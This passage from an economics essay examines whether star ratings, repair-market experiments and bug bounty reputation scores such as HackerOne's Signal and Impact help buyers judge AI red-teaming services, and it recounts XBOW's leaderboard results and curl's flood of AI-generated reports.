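$$\Delta w = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(q_H - q_L)^2}{k - pk^2}$$

Suppose half of workers are good, good workers succeed 80% of the time and bad ones 20%, and a successful job is worth $1,000. If everyone reports honestly, a worker whose last rating was good can expect $680 for the next job and one whose last rating was bad can expect $320, so the penalty for a bad rating is $360. Suppose also that honesty is worth $120 to every employer, and that *c*, the share of the worker's loss that an employer feels, varies evenly from 0 to 1. Any employer with *c* above one third will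 then prefer to lie.

As employers start lying, others value a good rating less, so the penalty shrinks and the pressure to lie eases. In this example, the market settles when half of employers are honest and the penalty is $240. By then, the share of good ratings has risen from 50% to 75%, although nobody's work has changed, and the likelihood ratio of a good rating has fallen from 4 to 1.5. A bad rating is as informative as before, because nobody in the model gives one dishonestly.

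The equation allows only two ratings, so it can't show the scale itself shifting, and Filippas and colleagues explain the shift with a verbal argument instead. When few employers give two stars, a worker with two stars looks terrible, so a kind employer gives three. Three stars then become rare and damaging, so the next kind employer gives four, and this continues until only five stars is safe. The equation doesn't quite support this argument, because in it the penalty for a bad rating falls as lying spreads, so the case for the drift rests more on the data than on the formal model. The argument does match what happened on Uber and Lyft, where, the researchers note, people regard anything under five stars as bad.

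Raters also seem to learn from one another to inflate ratings. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?* followed reviewers as they settled into a platform's community and found that newcomers inflated their ratings less than reviewers in a later "inflator" phase. The first clients to rate AI red teamers may not be newcomers, because many will have hired programmers or designers on the same platforms and will bring their rating habits with them.

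The model predicts more inflation where work is personal and each rating matters a lot to the person who receives it. A red teamer with three five-star reviews who then gets a three-star one drops to an average of 4.5, and the client who gave that rating has probably spent weeks talking to them. A film director, by contrast, will not notice one bad review from a stranger.

### What ten perfect ratings are worth

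Suppose good providers get five stars on 95% of jobs and bad ones on 85%. A five-star rating then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.12. If a buyer initially thinks a provider is as likely to be good as bad, ten five-star ratings in a row raise the chance that the provider is good from 50% to about 75%. About one in five bad providers would have a perfect record after ten jobs.

Ratings could have been far more useful before inflation. For example, if good workers had earned five stars 50% of the time and bad workers 16%, with equal numbers of each, 33% of all ratings would have been perfect, as on the freelance marketplace in early 2007. A single five-star rating would have had a likelihood ratio of about 3, as much as ten of them provide in the inflated example. These percentages are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones for 2007. But in an appendix to the 2020 paper, Filippas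 and colleagues present evidence that ratings on the platform became less informative over time.

Low ratings are more informative than perfect ones. In the inflated example, 5% of a good provider's ratings fall below five stars, compared with 15% of a bad provider's. One four-star rating therefore cuts the odds that a provider is good to a third, almost exactly cancelling ten five-star ratings. A buyer with only a few minutes should read the worst reviews first.

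The usual display, an average rating, makes a bad job harder to notice. If a tester has nineteen perfect ratings and a single one-star rating, the average is still 4.8. Soykoth and Pahuja (2025), in *The Psychology of Feedback Design*, explain that people judge the same performance differently depending on whether a site displays a score for each occasion or a running average. A list of individual ratings would at least make the one-star job easy to see.

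Inflation also affects which sellers get hired. Aziz, Li and Telang, in *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms*, studied a restaurant platform that changed its rule for displaying ratings. The resulting inflation increased purchases, but customers tried fewer new sellers and sales became more concentrated. This makes it harder for sellers without a track record to get started. Because inflation can increase purchases, a platform paid by commission may have little incentive to reduce it.

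### Changing the question

One remedy is to have clients rate freelancers with descriptive phrases instead of numbers. Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari tested this with some clients on a freelance platform. On the numerical scale, 80.6% of freelancers received the top rating, compared with fewer than 35.8% on the verbal scales.

The likely reason is that five stars has come to mean "nothing went wrong", so clients can give it without thinking. A phrase that compares the freelancer with the best person the client has ever hired is plainly untrue of most freelancers, and a client can choose the next phrase down without feeling cruel. A wider spread of ratings is useful only if better freelancers get higher ratings. If good red teamers got the top phrase 50% of the time and weak ones 20%, its likelihood ratio would be 2.5. If clients chose it for friendliness, the ratio could be close to 1 despite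 the wider spread.

It is also unclear how long the effect would last. Filippas and colleagues expect a higher ceiling or extra categories to help only temporarily. Once employers start filtering out everyone below the top phrase, clients will feel the same reluctance to use the lower ones. The private-feedback evidence from Filippas and colleagues suggests that this can start within months.

A stricter remedy is to limit how many people can get the top mark. The US Army, for example, lets senior officers give the top rating, "most qualified", to no more than half of the officers they assess. This works because one senior officer rates many people. A company that hires one red teamer a year has nobody to rank that person against. Yelp publishes the distribution of each reviewer's past ratings, so readers can see who gives everybody five stars, but this also requires reviewers who have given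 many ratings.

Platforms could also show each buyer the ratings of similar buyers. In an online experiment, *Beyond the Stars* (2026) found that these filtered ratings and algorithmic recommendations each restored gains to buyers with differing preferences, but delaying the publication of ratings did not. A bank worried about stolen customer data and a games company worried about offensive output would likewise benefit from separate ratings. However, a red teamer with eight reviews would have perhaps two or three from similar buyers.

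### Counting the clients who say nothing

People who don't want to leave a bad review can leave none. Filippas and colleagues found that employers who gave bad private feedback were far more likely to skip the public rating, which means a five-star average doesn't include the employers who skipped.

In Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis's eBay data, the median seller had 100% positive feedback, and even a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%, so the official score hardly distinguished one seller from another. Nosko and Tadelis instead divided a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including those that received no rating. Suppose two sellers each have 198 positive ratings and two negative ones, so both score 99% on eBay's measure. If one made 250 sales and the other 500, they score 79% and 40% on the new measure. In an experiment, eBay moved sellers who did well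 on this measure higher in the search results for some buyers, and those buyers were more likely to return to the site.

A missing review can be stronger evidence about a freelancer's quality than a positive one. If 15% of satisfied clients and 50% of dissatisfied ones leave no review, dissatisfied clients are more than three times as likely to leave none. Most missing reviews may still come from satisfied clients if there are many more of them, but an unusually high share of missing reviews is a warning sign. Freelance platforms could easily publish this share because they know how many contracts each person has completed. Buyers can sometimes estimate it by comparing a profile's job count with its review count.

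Platforms can also address missing reviews by paying people to write them. Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* discusses an experiment in which Airbnb offered guests a coupon for reviewing places that had no reviews. The offer produced more reviews, and more negative ones, but didn't increase nights booked. Many of those listings would have received a review soon anyway. AI red teamers might wait much longer for theirs, so incentives might still help them.

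### What private feedback adds to Upwork's score

Upwork's Job Success Score is the best-known attempt to use feedback that clients will only give privately. When a contract ends, the client can leave public feedback and also answer private questions that the freelancer never sees. Upwork combines both kinds of feedback with other information about contract outcomes into a percentage on the freelancer's profile. A freelancer needs at least 90% for Upwork's "Top Rated" badge.

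The Job Success Score can therefore reveal a problem that doesn't show in the star rating. A tester with a 5.0 average and a 78% Job Success Score has probably had some clients who left good public ratings despite being unhappy with the work. A buyer who sees such a gap should ask about it.

But the score has the same weakness as the one introduced in 2015. Clients' individual answers are private, but they have a public effect, so a client who knows that a lukewarm answer could make a freelancer lose the badge has a reason to soften it. Making ratings harder to trace does not seem to remove much of the pressure. On Airbnb, revealing hosts' and guests' reviews simultaneously reduced the share of five-star ratings by only 1.2%, according to work by Andrey Fradkin and colleagues that Filippas and colleagues cite.

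Private answers would probably stay more honest. A platform could still use them to decide whom to recommend, as eBay did with its hidden measure of seller quality. Buyers would then have to trust the platform's ranking without seeing the evidence for it, and freelancers would have no way to contest a bad result.

### Bought and fake reviews

Everything so far assumes that real clients left the ratings. To detect reviews that hotels had planted, Dina Mayzlin and colleagues compared hotel reviews on Expedia, where only paying guests could post, with those on TripAdvisor, where anyone could. Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas found that suspicious restaurant reviews on Yelp had become more common over time, and that restaurants used fakes to praise themselves and to harm competitors.

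Freelance platforms are better protected because only someone who has paid for a job can rate it. Filippas and colleagues say this kind of fraud is impossible on the marketplace they studied, but that seems too strong. A seller can ask a friend to place an order and then privately refund the friend, losing only the platform's fee. If the platform keeps 20%, a five-star review for a $100 chatbot scan costs $20. Weighting ratings by job value, as that marketplace did, makes the trick more expensive, since a fake $20,000 assessment would cost $4,000.

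In the US, a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned the sale and purchase of fake consumer reviews since October 2024, including those written by AI or by people who never used the service. It also forbids businesses from offering payment on condition that a review is positive or negative, and restricts undisclosed reviews by a company's own managers and employees. The rule does not stop real clients from giving five stars out of kindness. Businesses that knowingly break it can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

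The remedies for noise, fraud and inflation can conflict. *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of the evidence, separates errors that push all ratings in one direction from random errors that cancel out over many reviews. Collecting more reviews reduces the random errors but may let in more fakes. It does not reduce inflation, because when clients give generous ratings out of kindness, adding more of those ratings still leaves the average too high.

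### When ratings still work

Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) are more optimistic. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, they built a model in which what people already know about a seller affects whether they leave a rating, and fitted it to eBay data. In the fitted model, buyers could predict a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time after 25 transactions. Ratings can be useful even when averages are high, if the rare bad ratings go mostly to bad sellers.

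The private answers from the freelance marketplace also partly support this view. In the table's combined rows, about 90% of employers who would hire the worker again gave a public rating above 4.75, compared with 26% of those who would not. The likelihood ratio is about 3.5, so public ratings were still a decent guide to whether the employer who gave them was happy.

Ratings were a weaker guide to the worker's quality. Suppose good workers satisfy 95% of employers and bad ones satisfy 75%. At the rates above, good workers would get near-perfect ratings 87% of the time and bad ones 74%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.17. Even mediocre workers do most jobs well enough, which would limit how much a buyer could learn from one rating even if everyone rated honestly.

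Ratings can discipline sellers as well as inform buyers. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, which they had often used to retaliate. Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl found that buyers' satisfaction increased after the change, apparently because sellers took more care once unhappy buyers could complain without fear of retaliation. On oDesk, Pallais's data-entry workers earned more after receiving a rating, so employers there evidently gave ratings some weight despite years of inflation.

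These successes come from markets with many transactions, where the buyer finds out fairly quickly whether the goods arrived or the spreadsheet was right. An eBay seller can complete 25 sales in a week, but a red teamer who does one engagement a month needs more than two years to complete as many jobs, which is longer than the period Fiverr's public ratings cover.

### Few jobs, high stakes and confidential results

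AI red teaming has most of the features that encourage rating inflation. Clients know that a bad rating could seriously harm a seller who has only a few. They may also need the same person to check their fixes later, and may not want to antagonise someone who knows their chatbot's vulnerabilities.

Low prices also distort ratings. In the model of *Harvesting Ratings*, which applies to freelance platforms among others, customers rate value for money and leave a rating only when it seems worth the effort. A client who pays $100 for an automated scan may be delighted with any report. One who pays $20,000 expects much more, so a careful tester could end up with a lower average rating than someone who runs a script.

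Weighting ratings by contract value, as the freelance marketplace did, doesn't solve this. If a tester had completed nine $100 scans and one $20,000 assessment, the assessment client's rating would determine about 96% of the score, even though the profile would show ten ratings.

Having so few clients also makes it harder to protect their anonymity. A tester who gets five private ratings a year would see the combined score change once a year, and could probably guess which client caused a drop. Counting missing reviews also works poorly when contracts are confidential. Some companies never review security testers, because a review reveals that they had a system tested and perhaps what was wrong with it. If 90% of both satisfied and dissatisfied clients leave no review, a buyer can't infer anything about a tester's quality from a missing one.

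A buyer can still get candid feedback the way the freelance experiment did, by talking to past clients privately. The best question is probably the one the marketplace used, whether they would hire the tester again for a similar project. Testers will offer their happiest clients as references, so the buyer should ask for the three most recent clients instead, and ask how many others refused to talk. Even a candid client can only report what they noticed, so it is also worth asking whether anyone later found a serious flaw that the tester had missed.

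## Ratings for work the buyer cannot judge: computer and car repair

Better rating scales and private questions can make clients more candid, but they don't help clients judge the work. Economists have studied how reputation works when customers can't judge quality. They created faults in cars and laptops and took them to repair shops, knowing what a competent repairer should find and roughly what the repair should cost. This let them check whether reputation led to better work.

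### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three ways experts can exploit customers who don't know what they need, and a red teamer could use any of them. Undertreatment is a cheap service that doesn't solve the problem, such as running 200 stock prompts against a chatbot that can issue refunds. Overtreatment is an expensive service where a cheap one would have been enough, such as a three-week engagement for a chatbot that only recites opening hours. Overcharging is billing for work the expert didn't do, such as billing for 80 hours after working 30.

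In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers have reason to be honest if the market meets three conditions:

- Customers are alike.
- Diagnosis and treatment are much cheaper together, so a customer who gets a diagnosis stays with the same expert for the treatment.
- Customers can check which service they received (verifiability), or the expert must provide one that solves the problem (liability).

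Prices can then remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose a minor repair costs a shop €20 and a major one €100. If the shop charges €50 and €130, it earns €30 either way, so it gains nothing by recommending the wrong repair, as long as the customer can check which one it did. Under liability, the shop can charge the same price for every repair, so it earns nothing extra by exaggerating the problem.

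AI red teaming fits these conditions poorly. Clients differ widely in what they need, and they can hire someone else to fix the flaws a tester reports. A log of attacks lets clients verify some of the work, but few testers could accept liability for every flaw they missed. The model also leaves out differences in skill and hidden effort. Dulleck and Kerschbamer consider those problems no less important, but less specific to credence goods. In security testing, they are probably the main problems.

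*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment with 936 participants that compared verifiability with liability. Buyers and sellers achieved 84% of the possible gains from trade under liability but only 16% under verifiability, about the same as the 18% with neither. Kerschbamer and Sutter think verifiability helped so little partly because some sellers are spiteful or dislike unequal payoffs, and mistreat customers even when they earn nothing by it. The result is discouraging for buyers of red teaming, who can get a log of the work much more easily than a guarantee.

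### Mechanics who missed planted defects

Henry Schneider's 2012 study of car mechanics is the closest of these experiments to a security test, because the mechanics had to look for unknown faults. According to Kerschbamer and Sutter, the data came from 91 undercover garage visits in a car with a loose battery cable, low coolant and a missing tail-light. Each time, the driver asked for a thorough inspection, a recommendation and a price estimate. The mechanics missed at least one planted defect in about 80% of the visits and made completely unnecessary repairs in about 30%.

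Schneider also varied whether the driver seemed likely to return. On some visits the driver claimed to be moving away and had moving boxes in the car. On others the driver gave a home address near the garage and mentioned looking for a regular mechanic. If reputation makes mechanics more careful, they should have inspected the car better for a possible regular customer. But the quality of the diagnosis, the recommended repairs and the repair prices were about the same in both cases. Only the diagnosis fee differed, at $37.70 for the apparent regulars and $59.75 for the others.

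So the garages seem to have competed for repeat business on the fee, which every customer sees, rather than on the inspection, which few can judge. With only 91 visits, Schneider could have missed a modest improvement in care. The experiment also tested only the effect of hoping to keep one customer, while a bad public rating can put off many. Still, it is the best available evidence on missed faults, and it gives little reason to think reputation reduces them.

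Reputation seems to have more effect on bills. Using tests of German garages by the country's automobile association, Rasch and Waibel found that garages overcharged more when they were less concerned about their reputation. They measured this concern by distance from the motorway, because garages near an exit get more one-time customers. Garages within 1.5 kilometres of an exit charged more often for repairs they hadn't done, though the rate across all the garages was only 4.5%.

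### Identical laptops, different bills

Kerschbamer and Sutter also worked with Daniel Neururer on an experiment, published in 2016, that measured overcharging at 61 Austrian computer shops. They disabled a memory module in identical refurbished computers, a fault that any repairer should recognise from the error message. Some customers only asked for a bill, while others said they needed it for an insurance claim. The shops charged the first group €70 on average and the second group €129.

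Afterwards, the university's IT department inspected the computers to see what the shops had done. About a third of the price difference came from unnecessary repairs, and the rest from charging for more working time, about half an hour extra on average. Shops apparently expected less scrutiny when an insurer was paying. A red teamer might likewise expect little scrutiny from a company that only wants a report to show its customers, and skimp on the testing.

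Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, studied whether online information protects customers. They loosened the memory modules in working laptops, so the laptops only beeped and showed a black screen. The repair was to push the modules back into place, with no new parts. In the first round, 117 shops in five German cities serviced the laptops. The emails sent to the shops beforehand differed only in what the customer wrote about the cause or the price.

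| What the customer wrote | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing about cause or price | €38 |
| "I think it's the memory" (correct) | €45 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €50 | €47 |
| "I think it's the main board" (wrong) | €67 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €200 | €87 |

The wrong-guess figure excludes one bill for €450, which would raise the average to €85. The increases for the wrong guess and the €200 limit were statistically significant, but those for the correct guess and the €50 limit were not. Customers who looked up the beeps online would have found both memory and main board among the likely causes and couldn't have told which was right, so on average they would have paid less if they had not offered a guess.

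The threat of a second opinion does not seem to help much either. Kerschbamer and colleagues cite an experiment in which customers told German computer shops that they had already been to another expert. This did not lower the average price or make a successful repair more likely. In another experiment, a patient told dentists that other dentists online would also look at the X-ray, which reduced overtreatment only slightly, and perhaps not at all. A client who wants to check a red teamer's work probably has to pay for a second opinion rather than just threaten to get one.

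### When better ratings did mean lower prices

The second round provides the best evidence in favour of ratings. Kerschbamer and colleagues sent the same kind of laptop to all 58 repair shops in Berlin with at least three online reviews. For the same successful repair, the better-rated half charged €43 on average and the worse-rated half charged €60. The difference was barely statistically significant, but shops with more negative ratings also charged more in the first round.

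In the first round, the poorly rated shops also raised their prices most when a customer made a wrong guess or offered a high limit. This looks more like taking advantage of customers than covering higher costs, though higher costs remain a possible explanation.

Customers could hardly tell whether a bill was fair, so it is surprising that the ratings worked at all. Two research assistants each coded about 3,000 reviews of the Berlin shops. Rudeness and failed repairs lowered the star ratings most, and comments about price generally mattered less. So customers rated what they could observe, and the shops that did well on this also tended to charge less. Perhaps shop owners who treat customers decently also charge them fairly. The same could be true of red teamers, in which case a high rating for communication would be weak evidence of careful testing.

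Yelp uses software to decide which reviews to recommend, and it recommended only 23% of those for the Berlin shops. Positive reviews that Yelp recommended were associated with lower repair prices, while those it did not recommend were associated with higher prices, as one would expect if some dishonest shops had arranged positive reviews of themselves.

These results do not carry over easily to security testing. Every shop in Berlin fixed the laptop, so the study compares the prices of repairers who could all do the job. Their customers also knew from the start that something was wrong and could see afterwards that the laptop worked, whereas a company that hires a red teamer has no such visible symptom to judge the work by.

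### Rating experts in the laboratory

Few experiments have directly tested star ratings for credence services. In *The Value of Rating Systems in Credence Goods Markets*, Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues (2025) set up a laboratory market in which experts knew better than customers which service was appropriate. Adding public five-star ratings significantly improved market outcomes. The ratings were a good substitute for personal experience with an expert, but added little when customers already had that experience, mainly because the market was already working well.

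This favours ratings, especially as most buyers of AI red teaming will be hiring a tester for the first time. But how much it matters depends on what customers learn after paying. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's standard account, customers can at least see whether the problem still exists, so they can punish undertreatment with a bad rating. Red-teaming clients usually can't do this because they can't see whether problems remain.

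In another experiment, reported in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024), customers who had been undertreated were much more likely to switch to another expert in the next round. Overtreatment had little or no effect on their choices. Experts could also invest in better diagnosis, but doing so hardly helped them attract customers. In red teaming, however, clients fail to notice undertreatment, so they would have little reason to leave a careless tester or to seek out one who had invested in better methods.

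Schniter, Tracy and Zíka (2021), in *Uncertainty and reputation effects in credence goods markets*, studied services that sometimes fail by chance. Under that uncertainty, ratings did not make the market more efficient, although sellers were unexpectedly more honest. Buyers gave low ratings when the more intensive service failed through bad luck, and high ratings to experts who might have sold it unnecessarily. A red-teaming client might similarly blame a careful tester for an unlucky breach and praise another for a test longer than the system needed.

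Even showing customers the prices and outcomes of other customers' jobs may not reduce undertreatment. In an experiment that Kerschbamer and Sutter describe, undertreatment was about as common when customers could see this information for all past jobs as when they could see it only for their own.

Competition can make undertreatment worse. In the 936-person experiment, with neither verifiability nor liability, undertreatment rose from 53% to 73% when buyers could choose among four sellers. The average price of the better service fell from 7.3 to 5.7 experimental units, and many more buyers traded. Freelance marketplaces put sellers under the same kind of pressure by displaying their prices side by side.

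### How a weak tester earns better ratings

So far, the worry has been that clients can't tell good testers from bad ones. If clients prefer good news, their ratings can even favour bad testers.

Suppose a strong and a weak tester each examine the same 100 AI systems, 60 of which have a serious flaw. The strong tester finds the flaw 80% of the time and the weak one 20%. Neither reports flaws that don't exist.

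| | Strong tester | Weak tester |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws found | 48 | 12 |
| Serious flaws missed | 12 | 48 |
| Clean reports | 52 | 88 |
| Chance of a flaw after a clean report | 23% | 55% |

The weak tester delivers far more clean reports, and more than half of them are wrong. Suppose clients give five stars after 95% of clean reports but only 75% of reports with a serious flaw, perhaps because the bad news delays a launch. The strong tester will then get five stars on 85% of jobs and the weak one on 93%. A five-star rating is about 0.92 times as likely for the strong tester as for the weak one, so it is slight evidence that the tester is weak. If a buyer starts at even odds, ten five-star ratings in a row lower the chance that the tester is strong from 50% to 31%. Collecting more ratings would only make the buyer more confident in the weak tester.

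Car owners seem to reward garages that pass their cars. California requires cars to pass an emissions inspection, which private garages carry out. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts* (Hubbard, 2001) found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. This gives inspectors who want repeat business an obvious reason to help cars pass. Garages' failure rates across all customers also affected demand. An earlier version of the study, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, examined why sellers help vehicles pass.

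However, a driver usually wants a certificate, while some red-teaming clients want to know what is wrong. If clients gave five stars after 95% of reports with a serious flaw and only 75% of clean ones, the strong tester would get five stars on 85% of jobs and the weak one on 77%. Ten five-star ratings would raise the chance that the tester is strong from 50% to 71%. Whether high ratings point to a strong or a weak tester therefore depends on why past clients bought the test. A security team that has time to fix the chatbot may welcome a serious finding, but a sales team that needs a report by Friday to close a contract probably won't.

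A buyer who reads reviews could look for specific findings. "Found a way into our refund system that we had missed" is much better evidence of good testing than "no issues, very smooth process", even if both come with five stars. If findings are rewarded, weak testers may pad their reports with trivial flaws, but clients can at least check findings, and bug bounty scores rely on this.

The preference for good news also affects how hard testers work. A strong tester who loses stars for every serious finding has a reason to stop looking early, and the client would have no way of knowing.

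### Waiting for a breach

One reply is that bad testing eventually comes to light. Iowa State University's *The economics of the automotive repair trade* argues that customers who return to a garage often enough may come to suspect that it prescribes too much work, and that a problem the mechanic only pretended to fix may come back. Similarly, an attacker might exploit a flaw that a red teamer missed, and the client would learn that the clean report was wrong.

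This would work if breaches were frequent, but most missed flaws may never lead to one that the client notices. Suppose 5% of missed flaws lead to a breach that the client discovers within a year. In the example above, the strong tester misses 12 flaws in 100 jobs and the weak one misses 48, so their clients would discover 0.6 and 2.4 breaches respectively. After ten jobs, 94% of strong testers and 78% of weak ones would still have a record with no known breaches. Such a record would raise the chance that a tester is strong from 50% to only 55%.

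The risk of being caught would do little to deter testers from skimping either. In the first section's example, a tester could save $20,000 by skimping, and honest work paid only if clients found out at least 40% of the time. Here a skimping tester would have a 2.4% chance of being caught on each job. Even if half of all missed flaws led to a breach that the client noticed, the chance would be only 24%.

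Breaches also tend to happen too late for the client to mention them in a review on Fiverr or Upwork. By the time a client discovers a missed flaw, the tester may have collected a dozen more good ratings.

After a breach, the tester can often blame later changes to the system. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a similar difficulty with car repair, where a car can break down a few weeks after an apparently successful repair for unrelated reasons or because the driver neglected it.

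Suppose 5 in 100 systems suffer a breach because of later changes, regardless of who tested them. The strong tester's clients would then see about 5.6 breaches per 100 jobs and the weak tester's about 7.4. If clients could identify the cause of each breach, they would see four times as many from the weak tester's missed flaws as from the strong tester's. If they can't identify the cause, the ratio is only 1.3, and a single breach is very weak evidence of the tester's quality.

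Other buyers may never hear about a breach. A company that has lost customers' data has good reasons to disclose no more than the law requires, and public breach notices don't usually name the firm that tested the system. Some attacks also leave little trace. If someone tricks a support chatbot into paying improper refunds, the payments may look like ordinary refunds in the accounts.

Ratings that reflect flaws found after the job should work best for chatbots that anyone can use. Strangers often start trying to jailbreak them as soon as they launch, and some publish what they find, so the client may learn within days that the tester missed something simple. A freelance platform could ask clients for a second rating six months after the job and ask whether others have since found any serious flaws. A second rating would help much less with an assistant that only employees can use, because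 a missed flaw could stay hidden for years.

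## Bug bounty platforms: scores built on confirmed findings

Bug bounty platforms score researchers on the part of their work that clients can check, which is the flaws they report. A researcher gains points when a client confirms that a reported flaw is real, and gains none for making a good impression without finding any flaws.

### From report to payment

A company that runs a bounty publishes rules on which systems outsiders may test, which flaws count and what it will pay. A researcher who finds a flaw sends a private report with steps for reproducing it. The company's staff or the platform's analysts then triage the report, checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. According to *Report States*, HackerOne's analysts can screen a doubtful report before the company sees it, and the company can ask the researcher for more information. A report becomes "triaged" once someone has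 evaluated it and a fix is on the way, and "resolved" after the fix. The bounty depends mainly on severity.

Triage takes skilled people a lot of time. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for moving data across the internet that billions of people use. His *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes seven experienced maintainers who spend from hours to several days assessing a report. They run the researcher's code, ask questions and agree on a severity with the researcher. If the flaw is real, they publish it with a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Only a small fraction of reports lead to a published CVE.

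Bug bounty programs were receiving many invalid reports long before LLMs. When HackerOne explained its scoring system in *Introducing Reputation*, Facebook was evaluating more than 20 invalid reports for every valid one, and on average 19% of reports to HackerOne's clients were valid. Clients needed a way to tell which researchers to take seriously.

### Reputation, Signal and Impact

HackerOne gives every new researcher 100 points. HackerOne's *Reputation* sets out how many they gain or lose when a client decides on a report:

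| Client's decision | Points |
|---|---|
| Triaged or resolved | +7 |
| Duplicate, sent before the original report became public | +2, or 0 if the client had already fixed the flaw |
| Informative (useful to know, but needs no fix) | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |

A bounty earns the researcher extra points based on how it compares with the client's other bounties. It earns 50 points if it is at least one standard deviation above the client's average, 25 if it is above average by less than that, 15 if it is up to one standard deviation below, and 10 if it is lower still. A $500 bounty could therefore earn 50 points from a client who usually pays $100 but only 10 from one who usually pays $5,000.

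Because the total grows with every valid report, HackerOne also publishes two averages, which HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines. Signal is the average number of points per report, leaving out bounty points. It also leaves out duplicates, informative reports and reports that researchers withdrew themselves. If *v* reports were valid, *n* were not applicable and *s* were spam,

$$\text{Signal} = \frac{7v - 5n - 10s}{v + n + s}$$

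so it runs from −10 to 7. Impact is the average number of bounty points per bounty, up to 50. A researcher needs more than three closed reports to get a Signal and more than three bounties to get an Impact.

Suppose a prolific researcher files 40 reports. Clients accept 20 and pay the lowest bounty level for each, close 9 as informative, and reject 11 as not applicable. A selective researcher files five severe reports and gets the highest bounty level for each.

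| | Prolific researcher | Selective researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 100 | 100 |
| Points for valid reports | 140 | 35 |
| Points for bounties | 200 | 250 |
| Points lost | 55 | 0 |
| **Reputation** | **385** | **385** |
| Signal | 2.7 | 7 |
| Impact | 10 | 50 |

Reputation alone doesn't distinguish these two researchers, but Signal and Impact do. The selective researcher would also rank higher on HackerOne's *90 Day Leaderboard*, which multiplies recent reputation by the researcher's percentile ranks for Signal and Impact.

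Signal has a large gap, though, because it leaves out reports closed as informative. If clients had closed the prolific researcher's 11 rejected reports that way, the researcher's Signal would have risen from 2.7 to a perfect 7, even though half of the 40 reports had led to no fix.

Bounty scores should be less inflated than star ratings, because a client who accepts a report usually has to pay for it and then fix the flaw. Clients may instead be tempted to underrate reports, since they can save money by calling a serious flaw minor or a minor one informative. Still, suppose 60% of a good researcher's reports prove valid, compared with 15% of a weak one's. One confirmed report then has a likelihood ratio of 4, compared with 1.12 for the five-star rating in the earlier inflated example.

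### An automated tester at the top of the leaderboard

In 2025 an AI system called XBOW became the first automated penetration tester to lead HackerOne's US leaderboard. According to *The Road to Top 1*, published by its maker, also called XBOW, the system had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Clients had resolved 130 and triaged 303 more, mostly in programmes that accept reports without necessarily fixing the flaw. Another 208 were duplicates, 209 were informative, 36 were not applicable and 158 still awaited a decision.

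By XBOW's own figures, clients had accepted 433 of the 886 reports with an outcome, or 49%, which doesn't fit its statement that clients had confirmed every submission. HackerOne's formula would still give XBOW a Signal of at least 6.1 out of 7 for these results, if triaged reports count as valid, because the formula excludes duplicates and informative reports.

This was still an achievement, because clients had accepted hundreds of flaws in live systems from a tool that worked without inside knowledge. XBOW avoided many false alarms by running a separate automatic check on each suspected flaw. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who worked on the system, argued for checks that don't depend on AI and warned people in NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". XBOW's security staff also reviewed every report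 before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required.

The ranking is weaker evidence of how XBOW would perform on a particular client's system. HackerOne offers hundreds of thousands of possible targets, and XBOW can scan thousands of web applications at once, so the company built a scoring system to pick the most promising ones. That is a sensible way to earn points, but a client who orders a test has already chosen the target. XBOW went on to lead the global leaderboard for the second quarter of 2025 and then stopped pursuing the rankings, as Waisman (2025) explained in *XBOW on HackerOne*.

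### How curl ended its bounty

XBOW's staff filtered their submissions, but many other people who used AI did not. By the time curl closed its bounty at the end of January 2026, AI-generated submissions had pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026). The project moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, decided this was a mistake, and returned to HackerOne on March 1. It did not resume paying for reports, according to *curl security moves again* (2026).

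The reports then got much better. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI-assisted reports were "typically accurate and correct", though far too long. Ending the payments may have deterred people who were submitting reports on the off chance of a reward, but AI models also improved greatly that year, and curl's experience doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Better reports did not reduce curl's workload. In September 2025 the project was receiving three or four security reports a week. Stenberg's weekly letter of October 24, 2026 describes a period with about ten a day, roughly twenty times the earlier rate. Many described real but far-fetched problems, such as ones that arise only with combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use.

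In response, curl has asked researchers since October 26 to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub. It closes any such report made through HackerOne as informative, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. A genuine medium-severity flaw in curl therefore now earns no points on HackerOne and doesn't count towards Signal. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity, so a curl specialist could do work of the same quality as before and earn almost no credit for it on their HackerOne profile.

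### Reputation as an entry requirement

Other bounty programmes faced the same flood of reports. Lee, in *Navigating the AI Wave*, writes that report volume more than doubled across the industry after new AI models and tools came out in February 2026. In March, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme for open-source software, because its triage staff could not keep up. Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026) reports that GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme. By August, Apple had capped the number of open reports, according to Ticong's *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (2026). Google had frozen its bounty for open-source software by October, according to Garland's *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (2026).

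HackerOne still allows AI tools, but its revised code of conduct holds researchers responsible for whatever they submit, even if a tool wrote the first draft. HackerOne also uses researchers' track records to decide which analyst should handle a report and how urgently.

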